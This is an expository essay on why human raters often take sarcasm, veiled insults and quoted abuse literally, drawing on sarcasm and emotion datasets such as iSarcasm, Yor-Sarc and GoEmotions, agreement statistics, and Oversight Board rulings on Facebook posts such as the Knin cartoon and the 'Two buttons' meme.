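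Reddit provides an estimate of how much sarcasm goes unmarked. The Self-Annotated Reddit Corpus, which *Was that Sarcasm?* (2024) describes as one of the biggest sources of sarcastic comments, has 533 million comments. About 1.34 million of them, or 0.25%, are labeled sarcastic because they end in "/s". Its creators kept only marked comments whose author had used "/s" before and so presumably knew what it meant. The marks are reliable, with a false positive rate of about 1%, but the false negative rate is 2%, which *Representing Social Media Users for Sarcasm Detection* (2018) points out is large compared with 0.25%. There are about eight unmarked sarcastic comments for every marked one, so the "/s" catches only 0.25 / (0.25 + 2) ≈ 11% of the sarcasm. Most of the sarcasm in the corpus is therefore labeled "not sarcastic" when a model trains on it.

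Authors probably tag sarcasm more often when the words alone might mislead readers, since that is when a tag is most useful. Tagged posts may therefore contain an unusual amount of sarcasm that readers would otherwise miss.

In 2013, Ellen Riloff and colleagues published a dataset that can be used to compare authors' tags with readers' labels. They collected 1,600 tweets with #sarcasm or #sarcastic and 1,600 without, deleted the tags, and had raters label the remaining text. Oprea and Magdy could still retrieve 1,832 of these tweets.

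| | With tag | Without tag |
|---|---|---|
| Raters: sarcastic | 345 | 26 |
| Raters: not sarcastic | 486 | 975 |

The raters labelled 58% of the tagged tweets as not sarcastic. Kappa between the tags and the raters' labels is about 0.41. Almost all the disagreements were over tagged tweets that the raters took as sincere (486), and the rest were over untagged tweets that they took as sarcastic (26).

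Oprea and Magdy treat this as evidence that raters fail to capture what authors intend. It may be, but the comparison cannot separate sarcasm that the raters missed from tags that never marked sarcasm. The authors' own explanations in *iSarcasm* rule out most cases of the second kind, and raters there missed 30%, compared with 58% for the tagged tweets. The difference could also come from the tweets themselves, if people tend to tag remarks they expect others to misread.

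Sarcasm detectors of the time did far better on tagged data than on *iSarcasm*. One neural network had an F-score of 0.87 on a large set of tagged tweets but 0.36 on labels from the tweets' authors, the best result among the seven models compared. Calling every tweet in the *iSarcasm* table sarcastic would give 0.32. These models date from before 2019 and are no guide to current ones, but the gap suggests that success on tagged posts was weak evidence of an ability to detect sarcasm in general. Part of the gap may arise because sarcasm is rarer in *iSarcasm*, which makes a high F-score harder to reach.

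### What an author's history predicts

A reader who knows that the sender is often sarcastic is more likely to read "Lovely weather" correctly. In *Exploring Author Context for Detecting Intended vs Perceived Sarcasm*, Oprea and Magdy (2019) tested how much this knowledge helps by training models to guess whether a tweet was sarcastic using only its author's earlier tweets.

On 27,177 tweets labelled according to their tags, the best model using only the author's history reached an F-score of 0.92, compared with 0.86 for a model using only the tweet. On 701 tweets from the Riloff data, labelled by raters, the best history-only model scored 0.55, compared with 0.71 for the tweet-only model. When Oprea and Magdy relabelled the same 701 tweets according to their tags, the history-only models' scores rose to between 0.77 and 0.83. They conclude that an author's history predicts whether the author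 intended sarcasm, but not whether outsiders perceive it.

The second half of this conclusion is unsurprising, because the raters saw only the text of each tweet and not its author's history. If a usually sarcastic person writes something that looks sincere, the raters will label it sincere even though the person's history suggests sarcasm.

The first half is less secure. Oprea and Magdy removed the sarcasm tags from the earlier tweets so that the models could not rely on them, but people who tag their sarcasm may differ from other users in many ways. A model could learn to recognise the kind of person who uses such tags while learning little about when that person is being sarcastic. The relabelling is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it raised the share of sarcastic tweets from 27% to 58%, which can raise an F-score by itself, and the test set contained only 62 tweets.

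Even so, the choice between intended and perceived labels can change which system looks better. Jang and Frassinelli compared models' answers with both sets of labels on replies where sarcasm and annoyance went together. BERT, an older model that they had trained to detect sarcasm, matched the observers' labels better than the speakers', with F-scores of 0.77 and 0.72. A small version of Llama, Meta's family of language models, had no special training and matched the observers' labels less well than the speakers', with F-scores of 0.64 and 0.70.

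### How far raters agree with each other

Most studies of sarcasm labels measure how much raters agree with one another, without contacting the author, and their results vary widely. In *iSarcasm*, the kappas for the three pairs of raters were 0.36, 0.37 and 0.39. By a common convention, a kappa below 0.40 is poor to fair, 0.60 to 0.80 is substantial, and above 0.80 is almost perfect.

At the other end is *Yor-Sarc* (Jimoh, De Wille and Nikolov, 2026), a dataset in Yoruba, which has more than 50 million speakers in Nigeria and elsewhere. Three native speakers with linguistic expertise labelled 436 short texts, about two thirds of them from BBC News Yorùbá, after practising on 20 examples and discussing them. Their pairwise kappas were 0.67, 0.75 and 0.87, and all three agreed on 83% of the texts. Jimoh and colleagues' list of earlier kappas, which leaves out *iSarcasm*, gives 0.56 to 0.62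 and 0.67 for English, 0.75 for a mixture of Hindi and English, and 0.81 for English texts on which the raters were confident. They regard 0.87 as the highest figure yet for sarcasm.

Shared culture and good preparation may explain some of this, as Jimoh and colleagues believe, but the choice of texts probably matters too. Their raters found sarcasm in 31% to 46% of the texts, far more than news normally contains, so whoever collected the texts presumably picked many that already looked sarcastic. The tweets in *iSarcasm*, by contrast, came from people who knew what they had meant, whether or not readers could tell. Jimoh and colleagues' guidelines may also have made agreement easier by telling raters simply to label a text sarcastic if it conveyed a meaning contrary to its literal one. But raters who applied this rule strictly would all agree that a mother who looks at a filthy room and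 says she loves tidy children is being sincere, because she does love tidy children.

The three raters also had different thresholds. One marked 200 texts as sarcastic, another 179 and the strictest 135. The most lenient and the strictest disagreed on 69 texts, and given their totals, the lenient rater must have marked 67 of these as sarcastic. (Jimoh and colleagues report a split of 42 to 27, which is impossible because the two figures must differ by 65, the difference between the raters' totals.) The lenient rater therefore saw sarcasm in nearly every text that the strictest one did. When the researchers talked to the raters afterwards, they found that all three had noticed the same signs of sarcasm but wanted different amounts of evidence before using the label.

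A dataset labelled only by the lenient rater would contain almost 50% more sarcasm than one labelled only by the strictest, although their kappa of 0.67 counts as substantial agreement. The agreement figures cannot show which rater's threshold is closer to what the authors meant.

Trained raters also find some kinds of sarcasm harder than others. For *Sarc7* (2025), four raters sorted 690 lines of dialogue into seven types of sarcasm, and a fifth rater agreed with their joint decisions at a kappa of 0.67. The raters had the most trouble with brooding, deadpan and polite sarcasm. All 690 lines were already known to be sarcastic, so the raters never had to notice the sarcasm, which is the step where a deadpan remark is most likely to be misunderstood.

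The lowest figure comes from *Comparing large language models and human annotators in latent content analysis* (Bojić, Zagovora and colleagues, 2025), in which 33 people, most of them academics with doctorates, rated 100 English sentences on scales from 1 to 5. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but can handle many raters and graded scales. Alpha was only 0.25 for sarcasm, compared with 0.95 for whether a sentence was positive or negative, 0.65 for emotional intensity and 0.55 for political leaning. Seven language models tested in August 2024, one of them with two different prompts, also reached an alpha of 0.25 on sarcasm. Some models' ratings were inconsistent when the researchers gave them the same sentences on three consecutive days. On a scale where 1 means perfect consistency, GPT-4's sarcasm ratings scored 0.30 and Gemini's slightly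 below zero.

The raters saw the sentences without context. "You've really outdone yourself this time" was meant to be extremely sarcastic, but it is ordinary praise if the person has done something well, and the raters had no way to find out whether the person had.

The raters probably agreed more than the 0.25 suggests, though. They found most of the 25 sarcasm sentences fairly sarcastic, with an average rating of 3.75 out of 5, and the ratings varied less than those for any other quality. When most items get similar ratings, people often agree by chance, so correcting for chance discounts most of their agreement.

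Kappa also depends on how many texts the raters call sarcastic. Suppose two raters agree on 90 out of 100 texts. If each calls 50 texts sarcastic, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.80. If each calls only 10 sarcastic, chance agreement is 82% and kappa drops to 0.44. This may explain part of the gap between *iSarcasm*, where about a fifth of the tweets were sarcastic, and *Yor-Sarc*, so kappa alone is not enough to rank the two groups of raters.

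### Why agreement does not show that raters are right

If two raters give the same text different labels, at least one of them is wrong about what the author meant, so disagreement puts a lower limit on error. The most lenient and the strictest Yoruba rater disagreed on 16% of the texts, so their average error rate must be at least 8%. Agreement doesn't put an upper limit on error, because three raters who all took the book-signing tweet as sincere thanks would agree perfectly and all be wrong.

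High agreement can also come from the way a test selects its material. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (Haman, 2026) describes a test in which models sort 1,000 posts about academic research into five categories, one of them sarcasm. Three leading models labelled each post, and a post entered the test only if all three agreed. The best low-cost models matched these labels 97–99% of the time. Haman says that this applies to clearly classifiable posts, and that high agreement is necessary but not sufficient. Two of the three labelling models had also written the posts, so there are no human authors who could be asked what they meant.

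The *iSarcasm* figures can be used to estimate how far raters share their mistakes. Suppose each of the three raters, independently of the others, recognises intended sarcasm with probability s and wrongly sees it in a sincere tweet with probability f. A majority then recognises a sarcastic tweet with probability 3s² − 2s³, which equals the observed 70% when s is about 0.64. The same calculation for the 13% of sincere tweets that the majority misread gives an f of about 0.23. Two such raters would agree on 63% of the tweets, compared with 57% by chance, for a kappa of 0.12.

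The real kappas were about three times as high. The raters agreed with each other far more than their knowledge of the authors' intentions can explain, so they must have misread many of the same tweets in the same way. A large enough panel would recover nearly every author's meaning if raters' mistakes were independent, but when a tweet misleads most readers, a larger panel is more likely to choose the wrong label.

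## Why do raters take words literally?

Raters often misread a text in the same way because they face the same obstacle. They may not see the conversation around the text, may not share the author's culture, may be in a hurry, or may answer a different question from the one the researchers meant to ask. The raters for a well-known set of emotion labels faced several of these problems at once.

### GoEmotions and the recheck

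Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues (2020) released *GoEmotions*, a dataset of 58,009 Reddit comments labelled as neutral or with emotions from a list of 27, such as love, gratitude and annoyance. The 82 raters were native English speakers from India. They were asked to identify the emotions the writer expressed, and they saw each comment without its author, its subreddit (the Reddit forum it came from) or any other information about it. Three raters labelled each comment, and two more joined if the first three had no label in common.

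Surge AI, a company that sells data labelling, later had its own workers check the labels on 1,000 random comments from the dataset. They judged 308 of the labels seriously wrong. For example, the original raters had labelled "Yay, cold McDonald's. My favorite." as love and "Yeah, because not paying a bill on time is equal to murdering children" as approval.

Chance could move the 31% by about three points either way in a random sample of this size, but other problems matter more. Surge profits if people believe that other companies' labels are bad. Its workers also saw the original label, since their task was to say whether it was reasonably accurate. And sarcasm is only one of six types of error that Surge lists, alongside profanity, idioms, basic English, American politics and culture, and Reddit memes. A rater who labels "hell yeah my brother" as annoyance has probably reacted to the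 swearing. Surge does not count the errors by type, so readers cannot use the 308 errors to estimate how much sarcasm the raters missed.

In *Rethinking Emotion Annotations in the Era of Large Language Models*, Niu, El-Tawil and colleagues (2024) ran a fairer test. They had GPT-4 label comments from GoEmotions, then showed American native speakers the human and GPT-4 labels in random order, without identifying them. The Americans preferred GPT-4's label in 66% of their votes. They rated the accuracy of the human label at 3 or lower out of 7 in 25% of cases, compared with 14% for GPT-4's.

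The test left out comments on which the two sources agreed exactly, but these were only about a tenth of the total, so including them would lower the 25% by two or three points at most. It also deliberately included more of the rarer emotions, which may be harder to label. The evaluators often disagreed with each other. Across the study's three datasets, even when all three evaluators of a text felt confident about its emotion, they preferred the same label only 41% of the time, against roughly 29% expected by chance. The independent check still supports Surge's general complaint that a sizeable share of the labels look wrong to American readers. But it does not separate sarcasm from other errors, and neither study asked the commenters what they meant.

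### Missing context

Comments in GoEmotions are at most 30 words long, counting punctuation, and many are ambiguous. In *Context Unlocks Emotions*, Yang, Kommineni and colleagues (2023) give the example "Noooo not the booze", which could come from someone who has just spilled a drink or someone turning one down. Raters labeled it neutral. Surge gives the example "We SERIOUSLY NEED to have Jail Time based on a person's race", which is alarming in a law forum but harmless in one about inventing fantasy worlds.

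Yang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to add a sentence or two to such comments to convey the emotion in the label. People recruited online then rated how well each text expressed its label, and the added context raised the average for love from 2.93 to 3.71 out of 5. This suggests that a little context can make an ambiguous comment clear. It doesn't show that the original raters had chosen the right label, because GPT-4 wrote the context to fit their choice. For example, one comment labeled admiration called a woman "crazy" and "the straightjacket type", so GPT-4 added praise for her dedication and passion.

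Better evidence comes from earlier studies that Niu and colleagues cite, in which raters who saw context chose labels closer to the emotions speakers reported. Without context, readers are bad at identifying these emotions. *Uncovering the Limits of Text-based Emotion Detection* (Alvarez-Gonzalez, Kaltenbrunner and Gómez, 2021) used posts from a social network whose members label their own posts with an emotion. Its trained models predicted the writers' labels better than human readers did.

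A rater with no context may not notice that anything is missing. The GoEmotions raters could tick a box if a comment was particularly difficult to label, and only 1.6% of the comments were marked unclear or difficult. Some doubts are probably hidden among the neutral labels, since raters were told to choose neutral when they were unsure. But the McDonald's comment did not seem doubtful to its raters. It contains "favorite", which Demszky and colleagues found to be among the five words most strongly associated with the love label. A rater who has only the words, like the reader of "Lovely weather" who cannot see a window, will usually do best to take them literally.

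### Cultural distance

Surge also blames the use of raters in India to label text from a mostly American site. Demszky and colleagues defended this choice in a footnote, citing a finding that Indian and American English speakers judge emotions along largely the same dimensions. But that finding came from a study of tone of voice, one of the main clues to sarcasm, which Reddit comments lack.

GoEmotions cannot show how much the raters' background mattered, because every rater was from India and no comment had any context. *How Do Cultural Differences Impact the Quality of Sarcasm Annotation?* (Joshi, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2016) compares raters from different backgrounds more directly. Two Indian linguists, each with more than 8,000 hours of experience labelling English text, relabelled 2,278 tweets and 5,854 forum posts that American raters had already labelled for sarcasm. The tweets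 came from Ellen Riloff and colleagues' collection, described in the previous section.

On the tweets, the linguists agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.69, but with the American labels at only 0.52 and 0.51. The Americans had agreed among themselves at 0.81. Some of the disagreement arose because the linguists had trouble judging how a tweet's writer was likely to feel. For "Suns out and I'm working, #yay", they were unsure whether a sunny day is pleasant, given the heat in India. They also took "Love going to work and being sent home after two hours" as sincere, because they did not think of the long commute or the possibility that the writer had lost the job.

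Taking sarcasm literally was not their most common mistake, however. The following figures treat the American labels as correct.

| | Share of sarcastic texts recognised | Share of sincere texts called sarcastic |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets, first linguist | 85% | 22% |
| Tweets, second linguist | 79% | 20% |
| Forum posts, first linguist | 67% | 7% |
| Forum posts, second linguist | 41% | 10.5% |

There were 506 sarcastic tweets and 1,772 sincere ones, so each linguist saw sarcasm where the Americans had not at least three times as often as she missed sarcasm they had seen. Joshi and colleagues report that the linguists became suspicious of every sentence. Readers who know they are looking for sarcasm, but don't know the culture well enough to tell when it is likely, may guess in either direction. The results for the forum posts look more like a bias toward literal reading. Joshi and colleagues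 suggest that the sarcasm there was often confined to a small part of a long post. But one linguist recognised 67% of the sarcastic posts and the other, who had the same background, recognised 41%, so much depends on the individual.

The American labels record only what other readers perceived, and two linguists over 50 are a small sample of India. A larger study, *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2023), had five people from each of Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States mark 1,580 posts as hateful or not. Each country's label was its majority vote. All five countries agreed on 56% of the posts. Australia and Britain agreed most often, on 84%, and Singapore and South Africa least often, on 74%.

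Small panels would disagree sometimes even if culture made no difference. To allow for this, Lee and colleagues repeatedly drew random groups of five from the 25 raters of each post and compared the groups' majority labels. Labels from pairs of countries agreed less than labels from pairs of random groups, by 2.58 standard deviations on average. After reading the disputed posts, Lee and colleagues attributed the disagreements mainly to different interpretations of sarcasm and to personal bias on divisive topics.

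One of the posts is a joke about trees in Harlem. Raters in four countries considered it hateful, but raters in South Africa did not. The words are harmless, and a reader has to know that Harlem is a historically Black part of New York to find the insult. One weakness of the study is that Singapore's raters, whose labels tended to differ most from the others, came from a different recruitment platform from everyone else. Some of the apparent cultural distance may be a difference between platforms.

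### Pay and time

A rater who is badly paid or in a hurry will probably stop at the literal meaning, but the evidence for this is weaker than for the other causes. None of the studies in this section varied what raters earned, though they do show that many raters are inattentive. Niu and colleagues cite a comparison of four crowdsourcing platforms in which about half the participants, and 73% on the worst platform, failed at least one attention check, a question that anyone reading properly will answer correctly.

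The design of a task can add to raters' mental load. In a study by Niu and colleagues, raters who chose from a list of 30 emotions spent an average of 25 seconds on each comment, compared with 18 seconds for raters who chose from 11. The raters with the longer list also found the work more mentally demanding and agreed less with each other, although the lower agreement is partly because they had more labels to choose from. GoEmotions used a similarly long list of 28 labels.

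Careless raters do not necessarily take words literally. For *Bad Labels*, the blogger koaning (2021) trained a simple model on GoEmotions and looked at the comments where it disagreed most strongly with the label. One comment began "love love love this" but did not have the love label, though a rater going by the literal words would have chosen it. The raters may not have been concentrating, or they may have chosen different labels from the long list, leaving love with too few votes, since the dataset's standard version keeps a label only if at least two raters chose it.

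This difference affects how easily the errors can be fixed. Extra raters often outvote a distracted one, but they don't help if all the raters lack the same knowledge.

Still, more time can help raters fill gaps in their knowledge. Joshi and colleagues' linguists could pause to look up slang and names they did not know. One forum poster was "sure that Terri Schiavo was fully aware" of all that President Bush and the religious right had done for her. To see the irony, a reader needs to know that Schiavo was an American woman with severe brain damage whose feeding tube was the subject of a political battle. The linguists searched for her story online. A rater who earns a few cents per item has a good reason to skip such a search, because it takes time and adds nothing to their pay.

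### Answering the wrong question

A rater can also give a text a literal label despite understanding it. GoEmotions raters were told to identify what the writer felt. A rater who thought the task was to identify the emotion the words express could recognise the joke about cold McDonald's and still choose love.

Mistakes of this kind are hard to find because they look like any other label. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to infer from a rater's labels which rules that person seems to follow, and calls the result an Annotator Policy Model. The paper distinguishes three reasons why raters disagree about safety. Some raters misunderstand the task or carry it out badly, which calls for better training and quality control. Sometimes the guidelines are ambiguous and need to be clearer, for instance if they prohibit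 offensive language without saying whether quoting it for educational purposes counts. And sometimes raters have different values, which calls for a discussion about whose views should count.

The method has three steps.

1. The researchers draw up a list of concepts, such as "user: asks for advice" or "model: changing the subject", and have a language model mark which of them each conversation contains. A conversation x becomes a row of ones and zeros, g(x).
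2. For each rater k, they fit a set of rules fₖ that predicts the rater's label from g(x). The rules have the form "unsafe if (A and B) or (C and D)", where the letters stand for concepts. If no rule applies, the prediction is "safe".
3. They fit rules to the labels of safety experts in the same way and compare the two sets. A rule that only the rater's set contains shows where the rater departs from the experts.

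Oesterling and colleagues first tried this on AI raters. They told GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe in one run and drugs as safe in another, and the fitted rules correctly identified which instruction it had followed in each run. Rules and similarly simple models predicted 71% to 83% of the labels from five ordinary AI raters.

They then applied the method to people, using the dataset that Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) describe in *DICES Dataset*. It contains 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe, and 123 American raters judged every conversation. The raters were supposed to judge the chatbot's last reply, but some systematically marked a safe reply as unsafe because the user's message was harmful. A rater who marks the post about the uncle as harmful makes a similar mistake by holding one speaker responsible for another's words.

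Oesterling and colleagues classify this as a failure to do the task properly, but the instructions may be partly to blame. The raters' screen highlighted the last reply, but according to Aroyo and colleagues, the questions asked whether "the conversation" contained harmful content. A rater who took that literally would have had to count the user's message. It is also somewhat unclear which raters produced the pattern, because Oesterling and colleagues analyzed all 123, including 19 whom Aroyo and colleagues discarded for low-quality work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label.

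The other two patterns involved ambiguous guidelines. Some raters objected when the chatbot asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic, since this could encourage the user to continue. Others objected when it changed the subject without refusing or correcting the user, which they saw as tacitly accepting what the user had said. The experts had labelled such replies safe. Here the experts were the ones who went by the words, which contained nothing harmful, while the dissenting raters considered what the reply implied. Similarly, if a dinner guest makes a racist remark and the host responds by asking about the guest's holiday, some people will take the change of subject as a tactful rebuke and others will take it as consent.

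### When is a literal reading an error?

Suppose two raters both mark "You're so articulate for someone from that part of town" as safe. One did not notice the insult. The other noticed it but thinks a condescending remark is not serious enough to count as harmful, a view the guidelines may or may not allow. Annotator Policy Models would describe both raters with the same rules if they labelled everything else alike, even though only the first misunderstood the speaker. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that the models reveal what raters disagree about but not why.

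Whether a literal reading is an error depends on what the rater was asked. It can be wrong as an answer to what the author meant, because the author may have meant something else. If the rater was asked how the text comes across, a sincere literal reading can hardly be mistaken, since it reports how one reader took the text. Safety labels mix the two questions. A rater has to work out what someone is saying before deciding whether it is harmful, and the label "safe" does not show whether the answer came from the interpretation or from the judgment of harm.

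Many disagreements between raters involve no error. Kucharski's *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?* gives the example of a GoEmotions comment, "Good because I've been waiting since September!" Five raters chose five different combinations of emotions, including relief, gratitude and excitement, and the commenter may well have felt several of these. Approval became the official label because it was the only emotion that more than one rater chose, although three of the five had not chosen it.

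Some researchers conclude that datasets should preserve every rater's label instead of reducing them to one, an approach they call perspectivism and have applied to irony in particular. *Perspectives in Play* (2025) gives a disagreement rate of 66% for EPIC, a collection of short social media posts that about five raters each labelled as ironic or not. One dissenter is enough to count as disagreement, so the figure makes disagreement sound greater than it is. If five raters each independently had a 20% chance of calling a post ironic, they would disagree by this measure 67% of the time. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes a larger collection in nine languages, with 94,342 irony labels from 506 raters and information such as the raters' age, gender and nationality. Those raters saw the post that each reply was answering, so they had at least some context.

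Perspectivism works well for values, where a majority vote would silence a minority with a reasonable point of view. It is riskier for irony. Perspectivist labels can usefully show that younger and older readers interpret a reply differently, but if the reply's author was being sarcastic, a group that took it as praise misunderstood it. Keeping that group's labels as a perspective preserves the misunderstanding. But a developer who dismisses every unusual label as a mistake will lose the labels of raters who noticed something the majority missed, such as an insult that only locals understand.

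Asking raters to explain their labels would help tell these cases apart, but Oesterling and colleagues point out that it is expensive and that people often cannot report accurately how they reached a decision. Another option is to give raters the missing fact and see whether they change their labels. For example, a rater who marked "he spent three years on Mill Road" as harmless could learn about the prison there. If the rater changes the label, the original label reflected ignorance of the town. If not, the rater may think the insult is too mild to matter or that the speaker could still have meant something else. This check only works if the person running it already knows about the prison.

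## How do safety reviewers judge veiled insults and quoted abuse?

Two appeals about Facebook posts show in unusual detail how reviewers allowed a veiled insult and punished a user for quoting abuse. Facebook's moderators do much the same job as raters who produce safety labels, since both compare a text with written guidelines. Users can appeal decisions by Meta, Facebook's owner, to the Oversight Board, an independent body that publishes its reasoning. Meta must follow the Board's rulings on individual posts but not its recommendations about the rules.

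### The rats of Knin

In December 2021, a Croatian Facebook page with over 50,000 followers posted an edited version of Disney's cartoon "The Pied Piper". In the video, rats take over a city and harass its people until a piper leads them away. The narrator ends by saying that the rats "disappeared forever from these lands" and that everyone lived happily ever after. Neither the video nor its caption names Serbs, but the Oversight Board's *Knin cartoon* (2022) explains how the details show that the rats represent the Serbs of Knin, a city in Croatia.

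| In the cartoon | What the viewer has to know |
|---|---|
| The city is called Knin instead of Hamelin | Knin was the capital of a breakaway Serb state during the war of 1991–1995 |
| The rats want a "pure rat country" and persecute the people | Many Croats lost their homes in Knin in those years |
| The piper comes from the village of Čavoglave | It is the birthplace of the singer of Thompson, a band known for an anti-Serb war song |
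| The rats' favourite song praises "Momčilo the warlord" | Momčilo Dujić, a Serbian Orthodox priest, led Serbian forces in the Second World War |
| The piper herds the rats into a tractor, which disappears | Some Serbs fled on tractors in 1995, when the Croatian army retook Knin |

In Grice's example, the remark that a bank employee "hasn't been to prison yet" depends on a single unstated premise. The cartoon gives several hints at the same insult, so a viewer who doesn't recognise the song can still work it out from the city and the tractor. Users reported the post 397 times, 362 of them for hate speech. One commenter asked whether the page had thought about the damage it was doing to Croats living in Serbia.

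Meta's rules prohibited comparing an ethnic group to animals that people regard as inferior, and its internal guidance mentioned vermin. But Croatian-speaking moderators found no violation in about 40 reviews of the post. After enough of these decisions, an automatic system rejected further reports without human review, including the one that led to the Board's case. No moderator escalated the post to the specialist teams that can consider intent and context.

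Meta then changed its mind twice. When the Board selected the case for full review in January 2022, Meta's policy team decided that the cartoon violated the spirit of the hate speech rule, though not its letter, and removed it. Later, while drafting its explanation for the Board, Meta concluded that the cartoon violated the letter as well and that every earlier review had been wrong.

### Did the moderators miss the insult?

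The Board inferred from the moderators' decisions that they consistently took the rule to require an explicit comparison between Serbs and rats. Other evidence supports this inference. Meta instructed moderators to apply the letter of the rule and not to evaluate intent. It also told the Board that the earlier decisions were based on the assumption that the letter did not cover implicit references to ethnicity. Meta's policy team made the same assumption at first, although the team evidently understood the cartoon, since they removed it as hate speech.

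The previous section suggested giving raters a missing fact to see whether they change their labels, but the policy team had all the facts and still found that the cartoon did not violate the letter of the rule. Meta also said the cartoon did not violate a separate rule against threats, because a violation would require "a more overt connection" between the rats and the violent displacement of Serbs. But that rule expressly covers veiled threats that refer to historical violence.

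The lack of escalation is harder to explain. Meta encouraged moderators to escalate posts when in doubt, and a moderator who saw that the rats were Serbs had good reason to. Some moderators may have missed the insult, since a person can speak Croatian without knowing much about a war that ended 26 years earlier. Others may have thought the cartoon was satire or had no objection to it. The user reports are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the post had over 380,000 views and people who missed the insult had no reason to report it.

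Still, a moderator who was sure the letter of the rule allowed the post would not have been in doubt. A literal reading of the rule therefore explains the decisions better than ignorance does, because it could affect every moderator in the same way, while ignorance would have had to affect nearly all of them despite the many hints. The labels alone cannot show which explanation is right, because "non-violating" fits both.

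The Oversight Board recommended that Meta tell its reviewers the policy prohibits even implicit references to protected groups if people would reasonably understand them. In *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Video of an Edited Cartoon*, Meta agreed only in part. It would remove implicit hate speech if someone escalated the post and Meta could reasonably understand the user's intent. This would not have helped with the cartoon, which went through about 40 reviews without being escalated.

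Clearer rules may not be enough either. They can help a reviewer who thinks hints don't count, but not one who doesn't notice the hints or doesn't care. In January 2024, the Board overturned Meta's decision to leave up a Polish post that showed curtains in the colours of the transgender pride flag with the text "Curtains that hang themselves". The user's profile said, "I am a transphobe". According to Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *The Case of Post in Polish targeting trans people* (2024), the Board found the policies clear and precise, and blamed their enforcement. Riley (2024) reports the Board's concern that reviewers had missed the context clues or perhaps deliberately ignored them.

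### Two buttons

In December 2020, a Facebook user in the United States posted a version of a popular meme in which a sweating cartoon character has to choose between two red buttons. A Turkish flag covered the character's face. One button said, "The Armenian Genocide is a lie", and the other, "The Armenians were terrorists that deserved it".

Two moderators found that the meme violated the rules, one because they considered it hate speech and the other because they thought it was cruel and insensitive. After the user appealed, Facebook decided the meme was hate speech because the second button called Armenians terrorists. It did not consider the first button a violation. Judging the statements separately hides the contradiction the joke depends on, between claiming that the genocide never happened and claiming that Armenians deserved it.

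The meme is a case of echoic mention, so a reader has to recognise that the buttons repeat a thought, whose thought it is, and that the user rejects it. The meme's format helps with the first step, because the buttons represent the character's options and not necessarily the user's views. The flag identifies the thought as the Turkish government's. The sweat and the contradiction suggest that the user rejects it, because they make the government look ridiculous for wanting to press both buttons.

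Facebook's rules already allowed users to share someone else's hate speech to condemn it, if they made their intention clear. Facebook argued that the meme's sweating character could be either condemning the statements or embracing them. In the Oversight Board's *“Two buttons” meme* decision, a majority disagreed and had the comment restored. They found that the user attributed the statements to the Turkish government to condemn its position. They also pointed to the thinking-face emoji above the meme, which people often use sarcastically, and argued that satire loses some of its effect if people have to declare their intent.

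A minority of the Board thought the user might have been endorsing the statements. They accepted that satire involves ambiguity, but not about whether it targets the Turkish government or the Armenian people. They also thought that the statements could hurt people whose ancestors had suffered genocide, and that the user had not properly explained the humour. The user's appeal said only that the comment pointed out "the irony of a particular historical event", without mentioning Turkey or denial. The surrounding conversation didn't make the user's meaning clearer, since the user had posted the meme in reply to a picture of a person in a niqab.

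The majority's interpretation is more convincing, because someone who sincerely held both views would have little reason to present them as an embarrassing dilemma. But the minority could accept this and still vote for removal, because the rule required the user's intention to be clear, not just more probable than the alternative.

Besides restoring the comment, the Board recommended giving moderators more time and access to local teams who know the background, and letting users say in an appeal that they had quoted abuse to condemn it. It also found that Facebook had an exception for satire that its public rules did not mention. Meta's *comment related to armenian people and the armenian genocide* (2023) nevertheless says that the company does not allow hate speech "even in the context of satire".

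### What happens when the intent is unclear

Meta treats unclear intent differently for veiled insults and quoted abuse. According to its replies, Meta leaves up a post that may contain implicit hate speech if it cannot tell what the user meant. One of its examples is a picture of a neo-Nazi rally with the caption "wow", which could express admiration or horror. If a user repeats someone else's hateful words and the intention is unclear, its current *Hateful Conduct* rules allow Meta to remove the post.

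Both defaults follow the literal words. When the meaning is in doubt, a post with harmless wording stays up, and one with offensive wording may come down. Removing every post that might contain a hint would also remove many innocent ones, and allowing every ambiguous quotation would give people an easy excuse for abuse. But safety labels produced under such rules would be biased toward literal readings even if the reviewers understood every post.

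### What a crowd can label

The Board's cases are too few and too unusual to show how often reviewers make these mistakes. Datasets of hateful posts have more examples, although older ones relied heavily on lists of offensive words and so contained little veiled abuse. ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Hatred*, built an early benchmark for implicit hate speech. They collected tweets from 2015 to 2017 by prominent American hate groups and filtered out those with explicit slurs or swearing. Their six categories of implicit hate are:

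- white grievance, which presents the majority as the real victims of racism;
- incitement to violence, which includes praising hate groups and their ideologies;
- language implying that a group is inferior;
- irony;
- stereotypes and misinformation;
- threats and intimidation, including threats to people's rights.

One example of irony is "Horrors... Disney will be forced into hiring Americans". Coming from a hate group, this implies that Disney employs too many people who aren't white, but it could be an ordinary complaint about jobs if another account posted it.

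In the first of ElSherief and colleagues' two labelling stages, three crowd workers who had read definitions and passed a short test marked each tweet as explicit hate, implicit hate or not hateful. At least two of the three agreed on 95.3% of the tweets, but with only three labels, a majority is likely by chance. The final labels were about 69% not hateful, 26% implicit hate and 5% explicit hate, and workers choosing at random in these proportions would also have produced a majority for about 95% of the tweets. All three workers agreed on 45.6%, compared with about 35% for random choices. Individual workers may have used the rarer labels more often than the final proportions suggest, which would make chance agreement somewhat lower.

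The second stage sorted the implicit hate into the six categories. The distinctions were too subtle for the crowd workers, who agreed less than 30% of the time. ElSherief and colleagues hired three research assistants and trained them on seven practice batches, discussing disagreements after each one. The assistants' agreement (kappa) reached 0.61 and was 0.55 in a check halfway through the work.

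The assistants also decided that about 15% of the tweets the crowd had labeled "implicit hate" were not hateful, which reduced the number from 4,909 to 4,153. They did not recheck the 13,291 tweets that the crowd had marked as not hateful, so the second stage could correct false alarms but not missed insults.

The dataset also records the target and implied statement of each hateful tweet. Two people wrote these for 6,346 tweets, after ElSherief and colleagues had added more examples of the rarer categories. For a tweet that asked how Mexico was doing these days, the implied statement was that Mexicans are incompetent. Such a statement shows whether the rater understood the insult, which a "hateful" label alone does not.

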